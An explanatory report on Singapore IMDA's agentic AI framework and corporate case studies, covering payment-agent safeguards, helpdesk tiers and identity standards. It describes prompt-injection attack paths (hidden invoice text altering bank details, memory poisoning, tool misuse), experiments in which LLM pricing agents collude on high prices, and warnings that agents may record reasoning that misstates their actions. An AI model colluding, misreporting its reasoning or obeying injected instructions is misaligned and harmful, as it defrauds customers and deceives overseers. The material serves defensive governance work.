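In January, IMDA covered interactions between agents in two points, one about errors that spread and one about unpredictable outcomes. The May revision has a separate section on them. In it, IMDA notes that agents act too fast for people to stop every unauthorised action, and that asking staff to watch constantly leads to fatigue and automation bias. Agents that work together often share memory and intermediate results, so sensitive data may reach an agent with weaker protection. IMDA names several new kinds of risk that groups of agents may create, but cautions that researchers are still studying how far they do so.

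Agent sprawl occurs when an organisation creates agents without managing them centrally. If the sales, finance and personnel departments each build their own, the organisation may lose track of who made each agent and what it can access. Older agents may also not communicate properly with newer ones.

Agents that share a goal can still miscoordinate if they interpret the user's request differently. Reid and colleagues imagine two agents responding to a power cut. One manages the grid and reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail but cannot yet carry a full load. The other writes public announcements. It interprets "stable" as "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.

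Agents can also conflict because their goals differ. In IMDA's example, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Both agents do what the company asked, but the company ends up breaking its promise to the customer. Improving either agent at its own task could make the conflict worse. Someone has to decide which goal takes priority and give both agents the same limit.

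IMDA's last category is emergent behaviour, meaning results that nobody could predict by testing each agent alone. The number of possible outcomes grows exponentially as agents interact. If each of five agents can respond to a message in three ways, one round of messages has 243 possible combinations, and each may change what happens in the next round. Reid and colleagues conclude that organisations must test the whole system, because agents that are safe individually may not be safe together.

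### Collusion between pricing agents

IMDA also warns of collusion between agents that belong to different companies. Pricing agents could observe each other's prices and settle on high ones without being told to cooperate.

Keppo, Li and colleagues tested this in a simulated market in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). They gave each seller an agent based on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and instructed the agents to maximise profit. In every round the agents set prices at the same time, then saw their own sales and profits. In most versions of the experiment they also saw their rivals' past prices. They could not talk to each other and did not know how customers would respond to a price. Each run ended when prices stayed close together for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The researchers ran each version 10 times.

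The competitive price would have been about $1.47, and the monopoly price about $1.92. Two agents instructed to value future profits settled at $1.80 on average, 22% above the competitive price. They often mentioned avoiding a price war in their written reasoning. Two agents that pursued only immediate profit charged the competitive price.

The effect depended heavily on who was competing:

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
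|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that wants immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Adding a third seller raised prices, but with five sellers the agents did not settle on a stable high price within 1,000 rounds. The risk therefore seems greatest in markets with few sellers whose agents have similar goals and information. Using models of different sizes offered little protection, because the smaller model followed the larger one. These results come from a few runs in a simplified market and do not show that companies' pricing agents collude in practice.

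The wording of an agent's instructions also affects the prices it sets. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) compared two prompts in a similar market, using DeepSeek-V3.1. Both told the agents to maximise long-term profit. One stressed protecting profitability, and 76% of its runs ended above the competitive price. The other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, and 29% of its runs ended above the competitive price. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced high prices but didn't eliminate them. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits worked better, bringing prices close to the competitive level. A company that wants to avoid collusion should therefore monitor the prices its agent sets, even if it has instructed the agent to compete.

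### Threat modelling and taint tracing

In the January text, IMDA recommended two methods for finding weaknesses before an attacker does. One is threat modelling, which means working out the specific ways someone could compromise a system. It produces concrete attack sequences that a company can use to choose its safeguards. In one sequence for the supplier-payment agent, a fraudster would learn a supplier's name, send an invoice with hidden text that makes the agent change the bank details, and wait for a genuine bill. The company can then look for the cheapest step to block.

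IMDA names three common threats. Memory poisoning means planting false information in the agent's memory so that it affects later tasks. Tool misuse means getting the agent to use a legitimate tool for a harmful purpose, such as emailing contract prices to an outsider. Privilege compromise means gaining or abusing the agent's permissions. IMDA advises deployers to update their threat models regularly, since a new tool or database can create a new route for an attack.

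Taint tracing, the method from CSA's guidance for mapping where untrusted data can go, helps to find those routes. Anything the model produces after reading untrusted text also counts as untrusted, or tainted, because the text may have influenced it. A partial map for the payment agent could look like this:

| Where outside data enters | Where it can go | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's invoice | Through the model to the supplier records | Remove the agent's ability to edit bank details |
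| A supplier's invoice | Through the model to outgoing email | Give the agent no access to contracts |
| A supplier's invoice | Into memory, and from there into later payments | Store only fixed fields, such as the date and amount |
| An exchange rate from an outside MCP server | Through the model to the amount of a payment | Compare the rate with one from a second source |

The map also shows why checking the invoice when it arrives is not enough. In the bank-details fraud, the tainted data sat in the company's own supplier database for ten days before it affected a payment, and by then it looked like a trusted record. The final version of the guidance, CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), includes worked examples for coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection.

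Taint tracing does not find every risk. It would not have revealed that the agent might confuse Harbour Packaging with Harbour Packing, because both names came from the company's own records. A company also cannot trace data through a system it cannot inspect. If the company buys its payment agent from a vendor, it may be able to follow an invoice only until its text enters the vendor's system, and would have to ask the vendor where the text goes next. IMDA added in May that outcomes are harder to test and anticipate when agents interact across organisations.

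## Dayos's IT helpdesk: deciding which tasks an agent may do

Before a deployer limits an agent's tools, it has to decide which tasks to give the agent. The framework's first dimension starts with this decision, which IMDA illustrated in May with Dayos, a Singapore company that sells agents for office work. Dayos used its own product, Hero, to build an agent for its internal IT helpdesk. The agent replaced ServiceNow, a widely used system for recording and routing employees' IT requests, or tickets.

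The changeover took 45 days and cut the company's licence fees by $121,000 a year. That figure doesn't account for the cost of running the agent. According to Dayos's press release *Singapore IMDA defines what qualifies as agentic AI* (2026), the basic version of Hero costs $60,000 a year. A customer with the same ServiceNow bill would therefore save about half as much.

### Three questions and three tiers

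Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three questions:

- **Severity:** how bad would a mistake be?
- **Reversibility:** can someone undo the action?
- **Feasibility of human oversight:** could a person realistically review each step?

The scores placed each type of ticket in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
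| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolve the ticket with the user, without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Accounting categories, links between systems, failed connections | Investigate and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Releases of software into live use, security changes, permission changes | Nothing; a person does the work |

In Tier 1, the agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it or objects. For example, if an employee cannot log in, the agent may offer to reset her password. If she replies that the password works but her phone no longer receives login codes, the agent revises its proposal until it can close the ticket. It records how it classified the request and how confident it was. A designated reviewer checks a cross-section of these records "biweekly" (presumably every two weeks).

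Tier 2 uses ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. If expense claims stopped reaching the accounting system, the agent could read the connection log, find a rejected login, check both systems, and conclude that a digital key had expired. It would then write a summary and propose a new key, but an engineer would have to approve the change. Dayos rates such changes as only partly reversible. For example, an engineer can restore an accounting category the agent wrongly changed, but someone may also have to correct the payments recorded under it in the meantime.

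Dayos currently considers Tier 3 work too risky for agents. It will reconsider particular actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have worked in live use.

It is unclear how much of the work the agent does alone. IMDA says it fully automates Tier 1, which is 60% of all tickets. A later company announcement, published in Vietnam Investment Review as *Dayos launches Athena as Oracle, Workday AMS replacement*, put the share of Tier 1 tickets resolved autonomously at 60%, which would be 36% of all tickets (0.6 × 0.6).

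### Scoring two tickets

IMDA gives deployers more factors to consider than Dayos's three questions. In January, it listed five that affect the impact of a failure and three that affect its likelihood. In May, it added two likelihood factors: whether an outside party provides or operates the agent, and how complex the whole system is. Access to external systems is on both lists because an agent can leak data to an external system and pick up a malicious instruction from one.

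The table applies the factors to two hypothetical tickets at Dayos. In one, an employee has forgotten her password. In the other, an engineer asks for administrator rights to the payroll system.

| Factor | Added | Password reset | Payroll administrator rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | | |
| Tolerance for error | January | One person loses an hour's work | The wrong person can read or change salaries |
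| Access to sensitive data | January | Needs only the employee's account details | Opens everyone's pay records to another person |
| Access to external systems | January | None | None |
| Scope of actions | January | One narrow function | Power to change what an account may do |
| Reversibility | January | Reset the password again | Withdraw the rights, but not any copied data |
| **Likelihood** | | | |
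| Autonomy | January | Follows a fixed procedure | Must judge whether the request is justified |
| Task complexity | January | A few simple steps | Depends on the engineer's job, company policy and existing rights |
| Exposure to external systems | January | Low | Low |
| Agent from an outside party | May | No, Dayos built it | No, Dayos built it |
| System complexity | May | One account | Rights may carry over into connected systems |

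The payroll request scores worse on most factors, especially severity and reversibility, so it belongs in Tier 3. Human oversight is also more feasible for it, because Tier 3 makes up only a tenth of tickets, few enough for engineers to handle themselves. If a person had to check every password reset, using an agent would save the company little time.

IMDA does not weight the factors or give a formula for combining them, so a deployer has to decide, for example, whether a very unlikely payroll leak is worse than frequent small delays. Dayos's three questions make this decision easier because they leave out most of the weighing. Severity and reversibility both concern impact, and none of the questions covers how likely the agent is to make a mistake or how likely someone is to deceive it.

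That omission matters for password resets. A mistaken reset usually does little harm, but an attacker who has taken over an employee's chat account could request a reset to get into the employee's other accounts. Dayos could keep password resets in Tier 1 and still guard against this by having ordinary software verify the employee's identity before the reset tool runs.

A company that buys Hero also should not copy Dayos's tiers unchanged, because an outside party would supply its agent. The company may have to move some tickets to a stricter tier until it knows how the agent handles them.

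IMDA added in May that ordinary software with fixed rules may suit some tasks better than an agent. For instance, a self-service web page can reset a password. The agent is more useful when an employee does not know what is wrong and describes the problem in her own words. Dayos could also have separate agents handle passwords and accounting categories, following the May advice on dividing work.

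### When a reversible action does harm

Dayos treats every Tier 1 action as fully reversible, meaning staff can correct errors "without any lasting damage". This is plausible for a password reset, but less so for an access request. Suppose an employee asks for access to a folder called "Q3 planning", and the agent grants it without recognising that the folder contains a list of planned redundancies. An engineer can remove the access in a minute, but the employee may already have read the list.

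The user's confirmation does not help here, because the user is the one who asked for access. Confirmation catches misunderstandings, such as opening the wrong folder, but not requests that the company should have refused. Nobody else is likely to notice the mistake either, because an employee with too much access has no reason to complain, unlike one who cannot log in because the agent wrongly reset her password.

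Meta treated even a brief data exposure as serious. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reported that faulty guidance from an internal agent led an engineer to expose company and user data to employees who normally had no access to it. The exposure lasted about two hours. Meta gave it its second-highest severity rating, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. A person made the change at Meta, so the case doesn't show how often agents grant access wrongly. But if Dayos's agent made a similar mistake the day after an audit, the exposure could last nearly two weeks, until the next audit.

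Dayos also puts "access requests" in Tier 1 and "permission modifications" in Tier 3, but the two overlap, since adding someone to a folder modifies their permissions. The case study does not explain how to distinguish them, and the agent itself decides how urgent and complex each ticket is. If it classifies a request for payroll rights as a routine access request, the ticket goes to Tier 1, where no engineer checks it.

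The surrounding system could still stop the agent from acting. Dayos states that Hero's access controls block unauthorised tool calls whatever the agent's reasoning. This works if the agent's tool can open only folders on a list of harmless ones, but not if the same tool can open both the staff canteen menu and the payroll records, because the system then has to rely on the agent's classification. Dayos could also make access expire after a day unless the folder's owner renews it, which would limit the exposure without requiring prior approval.

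### What an audit of a sample misses

The case study does not give the size of the audit sample, so suppose the agent closes 1,000 Tier 1 tickets in two weeks and the reviewer checks 50 at random. If the agent handled five tickets wrongly, each has a 95% chance of being outside the sample. The chance that the reviewer sees none of them is about:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The audit would therefore miss all five errors about three times in four. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to check about 450 tickets. If the agent handled 50 tickets wrongly instead of five, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them more than 90% of the time. An audit like this can reveal that the agent often misreads a certain kind of request, but it would probably miss the one ticket that exposed the payroll.

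The reviewer could choose tickets with low confidence scores to improve the odds of finding a mistake, but this would miss mistakes the agent made with high confidence. A better method for rare, serious errors is to check every ticket of a risky type. For example, ordinary software could list every time the agent granted access to finance or personnel folders, and the reviewer could read the whole list.

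The reviewer reads records that contain the agent's reasoning, but IMDA warned in May that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. An agent might record that an employee "needs the folder for her current project" when no such project exists. The reviewer would have to compare the record with the employee's actual job and the permissions that changed.

### OCBC's drafting system

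Many companies are limiting their agents' autonomy. At an industry event described in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing agentic AI systems in the real world*, an IBM speaker said that most of IBM's clients in the region were keen on agents that call tools and complete several steps, but were restricting autonomy for now. The Singapore bank OCBC, the subject of another of the May case studies, does not let its agents make decisions.

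Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private bank, uses the system for its mandatory checks that clients acquired their money legitimately. Relationship managers, who deal with clients, used to read hundreds of pages of tax notices, payslips and company filings to write a source-of-wealth report. Bank of Singapore (2025) announced that the system had cut this work from ten days to one hour. The manager uploads the documents, and the system drafts the report and checks the client's claims for plausibility against benchmarks such as typical salaries. The manager then corrects the draft and sends it to an internal review team.

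According to IMDA, OCBC gives each agent a narrow task such as extracting, drafting or checking, runs it only when a predefined workflow triggers it, and leaves every decision to a person. OCBC (2026) has since said the agent "independently initiates and coordinates tasks", including prompting follow-ups when information is missing. Both descriptions can be true if the manager's upload starts the workflow and the agent then chooses steps within it. But an agent that can ask for more documents has more autonomy than one that only summarises those it receives.

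Dayos's worst case, an action that nobody reviewed, should not arise at OCBC, because a draft has no effect until someone approves it. The remaining risk is that a bad draft leads to a bad decision. Suppose a client claims his fortune came from selling a company, but one of 300 pages shows that he owned only a tenth of it. If the draft omits that page, every fact in it may be accurate and the conclusion still wrong. A manager who spent ten days with the documents might have noticed, but one who spends an hour has to recognise the omission, which is harder than checking the facts in the draft. Bank of Singapore says the tool has made reports substantially more accurate, but it gave no error rates in its announcement.

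OCBC has also expanded the work it gives to agents. In July 2026 it launched HELIOS, a platform that completes most of the checks on a prospective customer before a relationship manager makes contact, and suggests people managers might approach as clients. OCBC aims to open accounts in 15 business days, compared with an industry median of about six weeks. The agents now help determine whom the bank considers. If HELIOS overlooks a suitable person, no manager receives a draft to correct. OCBC would need to assess this role as a new use case, even though staff still formally decide whom to accept or reject.

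### MSD's levels and limits on vendors

MSD, known as Merck & Co. in the United States, has about 75,000 employees and so many possible uses for agents that it can't assess each one in the same depth. According to IMDA, MSD's five levels of agency depend on factors such as an agent's permissions, the data it can use and how closely people supervise it.

Agents at low levels get a quick review, and those at middle levels go through an impact assessment. Agents at higher levels need a review by the company's IT architecture team, with testing where appropriate. For the highest levels, MSD is also building a control that will enforce company policy while an agent runs. The control will sit at the gateway through which agents reach the company's AI models, and MSD will not enable the highest levels until it is in place.

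Dayos decides which tasks an agent may do, while MSD rates each agent as a whole. MSD's method is easier to manage across a large company because staff can rate an agent once and send it to the right review. But the rating may become outdated when someone gives the agent a new tool. Dayos's method lets one agent work freely on some tickets and not at all on others, but it relies on the agent to tell the tickets apart.

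MSD has a default rule, separate from these levels, that agents in software it buys must stay on the vendor's own platform. An agent in a recruitment program could schedule interviews there but could not update the payroll system. MSD reasons that vendors test their agents on their own platforms but may not have tested them across others, and that standards for connecting platforms are still immature.

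This limits how far a mistake can spread, but not how much damage it does inside the platform. The recruitment agent could still reject every applicant. The rule also offers less protection as a platform grows. MSD plans to use Google's Gemini Enterprise in research workflows under a partnership with Google Cloud, along with other AI tools in manufacturing, marketing and corporate functions. If one vendor's platform eventually connects several of these departments, MSD will need limits between them as well as around the platform.

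### How much remaining risk to accept

Some risk remains after a deployer has chosen an agent's tasks and set its limits. In January, IMDA advised organisations to determine whether this residual risk is "of a tolerable level", and the May text kept that advice almost word for word. Neither version defines a tolerable level or explains how to calculate it, although both make an organisation's senior leaders responsible for its overall approach to risk management. GovTech's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* similarly matches risks with controls meant to reduce them to "an acceptable level".

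A hypothetical calculation for a helpdesk shows why the choice is difficult. Suppose a company expects its agent to make 20 small mistakes a year, costing $200 each, and estimates a 2% chance of a data leak costing $1 million. The expected annual loss is:

(20 × $200) + (0.02 × $1,000,000) = $24,000

If the agent saves $121,000 a year, it looks worthwhile. A large company could reasonably accept the risk, but a small one might refuse because a single leak would bankrupt it. The 2% estimate is little more than a guess for a system that has run for a few months. The calculation also counts only the company's losses and leaves out the harm to employees whose salaries or medical details leak, who get none of the savings.

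IMDA could hardly set one level for both a helpdesk and a hospital, but it could ask deployers to record the level they chose, their reasons and who might be harmed, so that an auditor could check the decision later. In October, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering further safeguards where the risks are high.

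## Terminal 3's payroll agent: limiting payments and access to personal data

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data-privacy technology, uses an agent for its own monthly payroll, and other software checks each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. Terminal 3 relies much less on its agent's judgement than Dayos, which relies partly on its helpdesk agent to recognise the tickets it may handle. IMDA added the Terminal 3 case study to the framework in May.

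The payroll agent handles both money and personal data. Each month it processes gross and net salaries, government-required contributions, and employees' expense claims. It then compares account details and pays the total in one bank transfer.

### How Terminal 3 limits a payroll run

Before each run, the human resources director issues the agent a "Verifiable Credential of Intent". A verifiable credential is a digital document that its issuer signs cryptographically, so software can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it. IMDA has tried the same technology for employment checks. In that pilot, described in GovInsider's *Singapore and India engage in cross-border DPI through verifiable employment credentials*, job candidates keep signed records of their qualifications in a digital wallet. Terminal 3's credential covers a single payroll cycle and sets:

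- which employees' records the agent may use
- the contribution rates that apply
- which kinds of expense the company will repay, and up to what amount
- a ceiling for the bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin

Terminal 3 keeps salaries, identity numbers and bank details in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a computer's hardware that other software on the machine cannot read. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) explains that encryption commonly protects data in storage or in transit, but an enclave also protects it during processing. IMDA's *Accessing More Data Through Trusted Execution Environment to Generate New Insights* and *Secure AI Inferencing* describe two healthcare trials in which IMDA tested enclaves.

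The enclave does all the calculations that involve personal data. The agent receives only a reference code for each employee and, if there is a problem, the type of problem. Because the agent doesn't have any salary data, a fraudster who deceives it through prompt injection cannot make it reveal a salary.

Every action the agent requests also goes through the enclave, which checks it against the credential and blocks anything outside the limits, whether the agent made a mistake or someone deceived it.

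Finally, the system records each step, including blocked actions, in a log that Terminal 3 calls tamper-proof, though "tamper-evident" is a more cautious term. In such logs, each entry typically contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, the codes no longer match.

The director approves the limits in advance, but the case study does not mention anyone approving the transfer itself. IMDA suggests human approval for irreversible actions such as payments, so a company copying this design might add that step.

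Terminal 3 also has a commercial interest in the design, because it sells a product for controlling agents, Agent Command, which it presented at an event called *Managing Enterprise Risk After OpenClaw*. Its case study does not report how many payrolls the agent has run, how many actions the enclave has blocked, or what the system costs.

### An illustrative payroll run

The figures in this example are invented. A company has 20 employees, whose base salaries total $100,000 a month. The director signs a credential that covers their records, sets contributions at 5% of salary, and allows travel and meal claims of up to $500 each. The transfer cannot exceed $105,000, which is base salaries plus 5%.

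| The agent's request | Check against the credential | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate pay for the 20 employees | All 20 are on the list | The enclave calculates $95,000 in net pay and $5,000 in contributions, and gives the agent 20 reference codes |
| Calculate pay for a former employee | Not on the list | The enclave blocks the request |
| Accept eight expense claims | Seven are within the limit and total $3,000; the eighth is for $620 | The enclave accepts seven and reports that the eighth is over the limit |
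| Pay salaries, contributions and expenses | The total is $106,000, above the ceiling | The enclave blocks the transfer |
| Pay the corrected total | The total is $103,000, below the ceiling | The transfer goes through |

The fourth request failed because the agent had submitted the expenses twice after losing its connection:

$100,000 + (2 × $3,000) = $106,000

The agent learns only that the total is too high. A payroll officer reads the log, finds the duplicate and removes it.

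### What the limits miss

The following month, employees claim only $2,000 in expenses. If the agent makes the same mistake, the total is $104,000 and the transfer goes through. The ceiling stops only overpayments larger than the gap between the correct total and the ceiling. That gap is $2,000 in the first month and $3,000 in the second, so the check is weaker in the month with fewer claims.

A ceiling on the total also cannot show whether the right people were paid. If the enclave holds an old account number for an employee, her salary goes to the wrong account without changing the total. A ceiling doesn't prevent underpayment either. If the agent leaves out an employee who earns $5,000, the total is smaller and more likely to stay under the ceiling. The company could catch this omission with a second fixed rule that compares each person's pay with the previous month's and holds any large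 difference for review.

The agent could also send the correct $103,000 transfer twice. Each transfer would be below the ceiling, but the company would have paid $206,000. To prevent this, the enclave would have to keep a running total or allow only one transfer per cycle.

The credential may be wrong. If the director types $1,050,000 instead of $105,000, the enclave will enforce a useless limit. If she enters last year's contribution rate, every employee's pay will be wrong by the same percentage. She may also have good reason to raise the limit, since many companies in Asia pay an extra month's salary at the end of the year, which would take this company's payroll to at least $200,000. If she raises the limit to $210,000 in December and leaves it there in January, the agent could pay everyone twice in one transfer. A second person could sign each credential, or ordinary software could flag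 any limit that differs sharply from the previous month's.

The enclave's software must also be correct. Hardware can confirm that the enclave is running approved software, a process called attestation, but not that the software calculates pay correctly.

Terminal 3 says that keeping personal data away from the agent eliminates the risk of a leak "by design". This claim is fair for data the agent never receives, but it doesn't cover a leak from the human resources system that supplies the enclave, or a director emailing the salary list to the wrong person.

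### Structural and prompt-layer controls

Terminal 3's design illustrates a general rule, which IMDA added in May, that deployers should prefer structural controls to prompt-layer controls, especially for higher-risk actions. A structural control is a limit that the surrounding system enforces whatever the model decides. A prompt-layer control is a limit written into the agent's instructions, which the model may fail to follow. For example, a $105,000 payment limit is a prompt-layer control if it appears in the instructions, and a structural control if the payment software rejects larger amounts.

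An agent that follows an instruction 999 times out of 1,000 would break it about ten times in 10,000 actions. A check in the payment software applies to all 10,000 actions, although a bug in the check could also affect all of them.

IMDA gives two examples of replacing instructions with structure. The deployer can block a tool or make it read-only instead of telling the agent not to use it, and can build the sequence of steps into the workflow instead of telling the agent to follow a procedure. IMDA also notes that instructions tend to vary between users. One department might tell its agent to "avoid large payments" while another names an amount, but a limit in the payment software is the same for both.

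Least privilege is the simplest structural control, because an agent cannot misuse a tool it doesn't have. In January, IMDA gave the example of a coding assistant that may not need web search if it already has the latest software documentation.

Some risks are hard to capture in a fixed rule. An employee might submit a $480 claim for a "client dinner" with a receipt from a toy shop. A rule that checks only the amount would accept the claim because it is within the limit. A language model that reads the receipt might detect the mismatch. IMDA recommends model-based checks for such cases, and its own example is harmful content, which can take many forms. These checks can also be wrong, and text on the receipt can cause errors. IMDA therefore advises deployers to add monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

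IMDA also gives sample controls for different parts of an agent. The payroll examples are illustrations.

| Part | IMDA's sample controls | Added | In a payroll system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Prompt the agent to check its plan against the user's instructions; have it summarise the task and ask for clarification; log its plan and reasoning | January | The agent asks whether "pay the team" includes contractors |
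| Tools | Require strict input formats; limit each agent's tools; withhold write access to sensitive databases unless it is essential; let users type passwords themselves | January | The payment tool accepts only a reference code and a pay period |
| Protocols | Use standard protocols, for example for payments; connect only to approved MCP servers; run code in a sandbox | January | The agent cannot connect to an unknown currency converter |
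| Exchanges between agents | Use structured messages instead of free text; limit shared memory | May | The expenses agent sends the payroll agent a claim number and a decision, but not the employee's explanation |

Two of the three planning controls are prompts, which IMDA now considers a weaker kind of control. This is hard to avoid because a fixed rule cannot determine whether a plan matches what the user meant. Controls on the other parts of the agent can be more structured. For example, if the expenses agent can send the payroll agent only a claim number and "accept" or "reject", an instruction that a fraudster hides in a receipt may still lead the expenses agent to the wrong decision, but it cannot reach the payroll agent.

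In May, IMDA also suggested putting controls on the MCP connection between an agent and a company's systems. Software there could remove sensitive data, log every exchange and block unapproved servers. Terminal 3's enclave has a similar position. In both designs, the control works only if the agent has no other route to the data or the payment system.

### When fixed rules are not enough

A fixed limit would be of little use for Cyber Sierra's agent, TracyAI, which fills in security questionnaires. These may contain hundreds of questions on topics such as data protection and access controls. TracyAI searches a company's policies, evidence files and past questionnaires for the answers. According to the May case study, a large financial institution in Hong Kong used it to cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes.

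After TracyAI drafts an answer, two model-based checks assess its quality. In one, a language model judges whether the answer addresses the question, matches the evidence and avoids invented claims. The other calculates scores for qualities such as relevance and faithfulness to the source documents. If the answer fails either check, the agent revises it. If it still hasn't passed both after three attempts, a limit built into the system stops the agent.

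During development, some answers matched their evidence but were wrong because the evidence was out of date. Cyber Sierra solved this by recording how documents relate to each other, with their versions and expiry dates, so that the system retrieves only current ones. This was better than telling the agent to beware of old documents, but it depends on correct dates. If someone forgets to mark a policy as expired, the agent may give an outdated answer that passes both checks.

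Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain systems for verifying data, applies different rules to internal and public-facing agents. Its internal system, L3, has 26 agents for tasks such as writing code, fixing network problems and preparing morning briefings. The company gives L3 as much information as possible so it can coordinate teams, for example by warning engineers that a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing event.

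Howard, its public-facing agent, answers outsiders' questions about L3 and the company. It has its own memory, which contains only information that L3's agents have selected. Employees read outsiders' messages and remove attacks and intrusive questions before Howard receives them. Howard also has instructions not to disclose secrets.

The separate memory is a structural control, because Howard cannot reveal information the memory doesn't contain. But agents decide what goes into it, so L3 could mistakenly give Howard a trade secret. Stability Solutions expects to stop vetting messages as Howard improves, and would then depend more on L3's selection and Howard's instructions, neither of which is a fixed rule. A list of documents approved for publication would be a stronger limit.

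L3's broad access also conflicts with least privilege. Even an internal agent can be given text written by outsiders, such as an email that an employee asks it to summarise. A successful attack on L3 could expose far more than one on Howard.

### Agent identity and permissions

Structural limits work only if the system can determine which agent is making a request and whose authority it has. In January, IMDA advised giving each agent its own identity. In May, it added that the identity should be cryptographically verifiable and that organisations should issue and track all agent identities centrally. A company could then find and remove the identity of an agent it no longer uses.

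The January text already included the rule that users should not give an agent wider permissions than their own. In May, IMDA added that permissions should generally expire after a set time or session and should not be transferable. Terminal 3's credential follows the advice on expiry by covering only one payroll cycle.

The three gaps in identity systems that IMDA has acknowledged since January could all affect a payroll agent:

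- **Static permissions.** A payroll agent may need to make payments on one day a month, but an ordinary account would let it make them every day.
- **One agent serving many users.** Suppose a payroll agent serves both the director, who may see every salary, and a sales manager, who may see only those of her own team. If the agent uses one account with full access, the manager could ask it who earns the most in the company. The system has to apply her permissions to her request and the director's to his.
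- **Agents that create other agents.** A payroll agent might create a sub-agent to check expenses. The sub-agent needs its own identity and narrower permissions, and the records should show which person's authority it ultimately has.

The May advice makes the third problem harder in one respect. If permissions are not transferable, the payroll agent cannot pass its own to the sub-agent, so another system has to issue new ones, possibly many times an hour.

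Technology companies are working on these gaps. In its May revision, IMDA cited Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud as examples of companies extending workplace identity systems to agents. It also noted efforts to integrate MCP with OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving software limited access to an account.

### Identity and payment standards in late 2026

Terminal 3 can use its own credential format because it controls the whole payroll system. When an agent buys something from another company, the shop, the bank and the card network also need to verify the agent's authority. In January, IMDA recommended standard protocols for agents' financial transactions. In May, it listed three commerce protocols, from OpenAI, Google and Alipay, without recommending one over the others.

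The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is developing common standards for AI agents. In April, FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on how agents prove whom they act for, along with work on payments by agents. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group, according to the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar. The group is starting from two existing designs. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says Google's Agent Payments Protocol standardises how a user's consent is defined and communicated, while Mastercard's Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify it as evidence. The specifications are still in development, according to FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*.

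EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, published a draft framework on 1 September. EMVCo (2026) asked for comments by the end of that month and may later develop the draft into specifications. The draft focuses on payments that a consumer authorises in advance and an agent makes later, when the consumer may be absent.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Each purchase may be valid on its own, but a fourth could take the total over the limit. EMVCo proposes a shared service where participants in a payment could look up and update the consumer's instructions. This addresses the same weakness as in the payroll example, where two transfers could each be below the ceiling but together exceed it.

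Companies have begun working on agent payments before standards are final. Mastercard has completed a live agent payment in Singapore with the banks DBS and UOB, in which an agent booked a ride to Changi Airport. The Paypers' *Mastercard completes first live agentic transaction in Singapore with DBS and UOB* reported that each agent has its own token and that the system gets the consumer's consent before paying. In September, McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reported that the three companies were trying to make their systems work together. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicted that merchants would have to support several protocols because no single one was likely to become dominant.

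Most of this work concerns consumers' purchases. For companies, GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of identifiers for legal entities, has proposed "Agent Mandate Credentials". An agent would use one to prove which organisation it represents and what authority it has. These would resemble Terminal 3's payroll credential but work between organisations.

The new standards may not require Terminal 3's other main safeguard, the enclave. In slides for the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), a speaker argued that Visa, Mastercard, Google and FIDO all require verifiable identity, but none specifies that it must be based on secure hardware. A signed credential can prove what a user authorised, but another safeguard is still needed to stop the agent from exceeding that authorisation.

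Singapore has not decided whether to build a national system for agent identity. On 4 November, member of parliament Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry where others could check an agent's identity and authority. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state at MDDI, supported the aim but said the government would build on emerging standards first, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

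Three smaller projects are under way. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, is working with banks and AI companies on a system that would check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction. The Domain Name System, which matches website names to network addresses, might also be able to identify agents, and IMDA is studying this idea with four companies: Google, Cloudflare, GoDaddy and Infoblox. GovTech is building an internal registry of the government's AI agents and the officers responsible for them.

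## Tencent's coding assistant: when a person must approve

Engineers at Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, use CodeBuddy, an agent that plans, writes, tests and deploys code. IMDA added CodeBuddy to the framework in May as an example of human oversight. At Terminal 3, a person sets the payroll agent's limits before it starts, and a hardware enclave enforces them. Tencent relies more on approvals while the agent works.

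By default, CodeBuddy's rules depend on the type of action:

| Action | Default rule | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files and listing folders | No approval needed | Not applicable |
| Editing files | Approval needed | Until the session ends |
| Running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) | Approval needed | Permanently, for that project or command |
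| Fetching something from the web | Approval needed | Not stated in the case study |
| Using an outside tool through MCP | Allow, ask or refuse, depending on the rule for that tool | Depends on the rule; a new MCP server also needs a trust check |

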